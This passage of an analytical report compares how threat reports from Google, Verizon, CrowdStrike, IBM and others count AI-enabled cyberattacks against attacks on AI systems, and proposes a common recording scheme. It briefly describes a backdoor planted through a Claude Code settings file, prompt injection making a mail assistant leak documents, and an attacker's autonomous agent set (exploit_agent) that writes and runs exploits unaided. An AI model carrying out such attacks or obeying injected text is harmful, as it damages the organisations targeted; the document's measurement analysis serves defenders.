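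The tracker is the best public example of the two catalogues being used together, but its labels could easily mislead. Attackers who registered AI accounts in bulk, or who downloaded software for pooling such accounts, appear in both lists, with an ATLAS number in one and an ATT&CK number in the other. Most of the 12 ATLAS entries describe attackers using AI. Only the compromise of LiteLLM (a program that connects applications to several companies' models) is clearly an attack on an AI system, though a jailbreak entry arguably counts as well. Adding up the ATLAS labels would greatly exaggerate the number of attacks on AI systems in the tracker.

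In a case from the November edition, suspected North Korean attackers posed as recruiters, using AI-generated photographs, to get into cryptocurrency companies. Once inside, they changed a settings file so that starting Claude Code would download a backdoor, according to Help Net Security. The case belongs in both parts because the attackers used AI to get in and then altered the software around an AI agent, although the model itself did not misbehave.

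News databases use yet another unit of counting. The OECD's incident monitor recorded the publication of CrowdStrike's August report as an AI incident, under the title *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems*. A report summarising a year of attacks therefore counts as much in the total as one chatbot's mistake.

### How Google decides that an attacker used AI

Google is more open than most publishers about its standard of proof. In the May tracker, it reported "high confidence" that an AI model had helped criminals find a previously unknown flaw and write an attack they planned to use on a large scale. It cited evidence in the attack code that readers can judge for themselves: long explanatory comments like those in tutorials, textbook formatting, and a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

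The method works only when attackers are careless. An attacker who deleted the comments and the invented score would remove most of the evidence, and the attack would then look like a person's work. A count of the attacks Google identified this way would therefore be a minimum, and the tracker doesn't attempt one.

Google also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells Mandiant's services and AI models for defenders. It would profit if customers accepted Hultquist's argument, reported in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, that companies will have to "embrace agentic defence". He may be right, since the attacks are getting faster.

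### Findings that expire between editions

The reports also cover different periods, and a few months now make a big difference. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had reported an attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish. In September, Google had still not seen attackers deploy "fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

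By mid-November, Google had reported on exploit_agent, a set of AI agents on an attacker's exposed server. The agents compare a web application's code before and after a security update, work out which flaw the update fixed, then write and run an attack for it, with no person involved. The operator seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The September and November trackers don't contradict each other, because attackers had changed their methods in between.

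In its May 2026 report, which uses data from 2025, Verizon concluded that AI mostly helps attackers automate techniques that defenders already know how to detect. It also warned that this assessment might already be obsolete, but readers who quote the conclusion tend to leave out the warning.

CrowdStrike's February report covers 2025 and its August report covers July 2025 to June 2026, so attacks from the second half of 2025 could appear in both. The August report also includes automated attacks for the first time, whereas earlier editions counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). The change is sensible because the report would otherwise leave out the attacks that agents carry out, but any rise since the previous edition could come partly from the wider definition.

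Even a simple count can come to mean something different over time. Google recorded 22 attacks on previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. AI may be responsible for part of the increase, but the count alone can't show that. Public collections of attack code have also become less reliable. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks on them that didn't work appeared online. Help Net Security reports that security staff had to check each one. Anyone who used published attack code to measure danger would have recorded a large increase in October, much of it from useless machine-written code.

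### Surveys that ask about both

A survey can avoid several of these problems, because the same people answer both questions at the same time. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* surveys business and security leaders. According to TechInformed, it presents AI as both strengthening defences and enabling more sophisticated attacks.

Opinions are a weak guide to how often attacks happen. Lambros and Wilson found that practitioners' ranking of risks barely agreed with the records. An executive who has just read that AI-enabled attacks are up 89% may well name them as a top concern, and their survey answer would then reflect CrowdStrike's figure rather than separate evidence. The Forum doesn't sell security products, but its members include large companies that do.

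IBM's survey of breach costs is a better basis for comparison, because it asks organisations about breaches they have had. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations in 17 industries and 16 countries and regions that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. It asks about both attackers who used AI and attacks on the organisations' own AI systems. The two questions share the same unit, denominator and period, and severity can be compared in dollars.

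Suppose that 90 of the 602 organisations answered yes to the first question and 80 to the second, or 15% and 13%. The comparison would be fair in form, but a gap of ten organisations could easily be due to chance. Dividing the answers by industry would make the comparison less reliable, since the 17 industries average only about 35 organisations each.

The larger problem is that respondents can report only what they know. A company may learn from its AI assistant's records that the assistant leaked documents, but it will rarely learn that a chatbot wrote the email that started the leak. The survey should therefore undercount AI-enabled attacks more than attacks on AI systems, which is roughly the opposite of the bias in news reports.

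The survey also leaves out very small and very large breaches. The breaches in the 2026 edition ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 compromised records, so a manufacturer that lost eleven contracts would fall far below the minimum. Many attacks on AI assistants probably resemble the manufacturer's case, exposing a few valuable documents and no customer database. IBM sells security and AI software, so it benefits when companies worry about either kind of attack. This probably affects how it presents the results more than how respondents answered.

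### The six reports against the five requirements

| Report | Unit | Denominator | Severity | Proof that AI was involved | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Varies by source | None | None in common | Experts' judgement of likelihood | Mostly 2024 and 2025 |
| Verizon | Breaches, and separately threat actors | 22,000 breaches, 793 actors | None across the two | Anthropic's records | 2025 |
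| Google's tracker | Individual cases | None | None | Analysts' stated confidence | About one quarter |
| CrowdStrike | Attacks by AI-using groups, and separately customers or packages | Not announced | None | The company's own tracking | 2025, then July 2025 to June 2026 |
| World Economic Forum | Opinions | Survey respondents | Level of concern | None needed | One edition |
| IBM | Breached organisations | 602 | Dollars | Respondents' own knowledge | March 2025 to February 2026 |

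Combining the reports doesn't solve the problem because they have different flaws. Verizon's 22,000 breaches can't serve as the missing denominator for CrowdStrike's 89% figure, because CrowdStrike counts attacks on its own customers.

### Has anyone built a common scale?

Several existing scales could make the two partly comparable, but nobody appears to have published results from any one of them for both kinds of attack.

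Anthropic's risk score is the most developed scale for AI-enabled attacks. Anyone applying it to the mail-assistant incident would first have to decide whether to score the chatbot's contribution or the assistant's. Neither the manufacturer nor the chatbot's provider would know enough to complete the rest of the score.

The standard 0-to-10 rating for software vulnerabilities has the opposite limitation. It could describe the assistant's flaw, but it can't rate a chatbot that writes a polite email on request, because that chatbot has no flaw. ATLAS's maturity labels provide a clear standard of proof, one of the five requirements, but they don't count incidents.

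The most recent international research agenda, the second *Singapore Consensus*, doesn't contain a common scale either. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its research priorities include shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents, which implies that such reporting doesn't yet work well. Prompt injection appears in a separate section on AI agents in the economy, where the priorities include better defences and monitoring but not shared reporting. A funder who followed the agenda could therefore pay for an excellent register of AI-enabled attacks but have no comparable record of prompt injection.

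A much simpler method could use the records that companies like Verizon and Mandiant already keep. For every breach, the investigator would record "yes", "no" or "unknown" for whether the attacker used AI and for whether the attacker targeted an AI system. Publishing the "unknown" answers would matter as much as publishing the others.

Suppose investigators examine 1,000 breaches. They find that the attacker used AI in 100 and can't tell in 600, so the true share is between 10% and 70%. They find an attack on an AI system in 20 and can't tell in 50, so that share is between 2% and 7%. The ranges don't overlap, so AI-enabled attacks were more common than attacks on AI systems among these breaches. If the investigators couldn't tell whether an AI system was the target in 200 breaches instead of 50, the second range would be 2% to 22%, and they wouldn't know which was more common.
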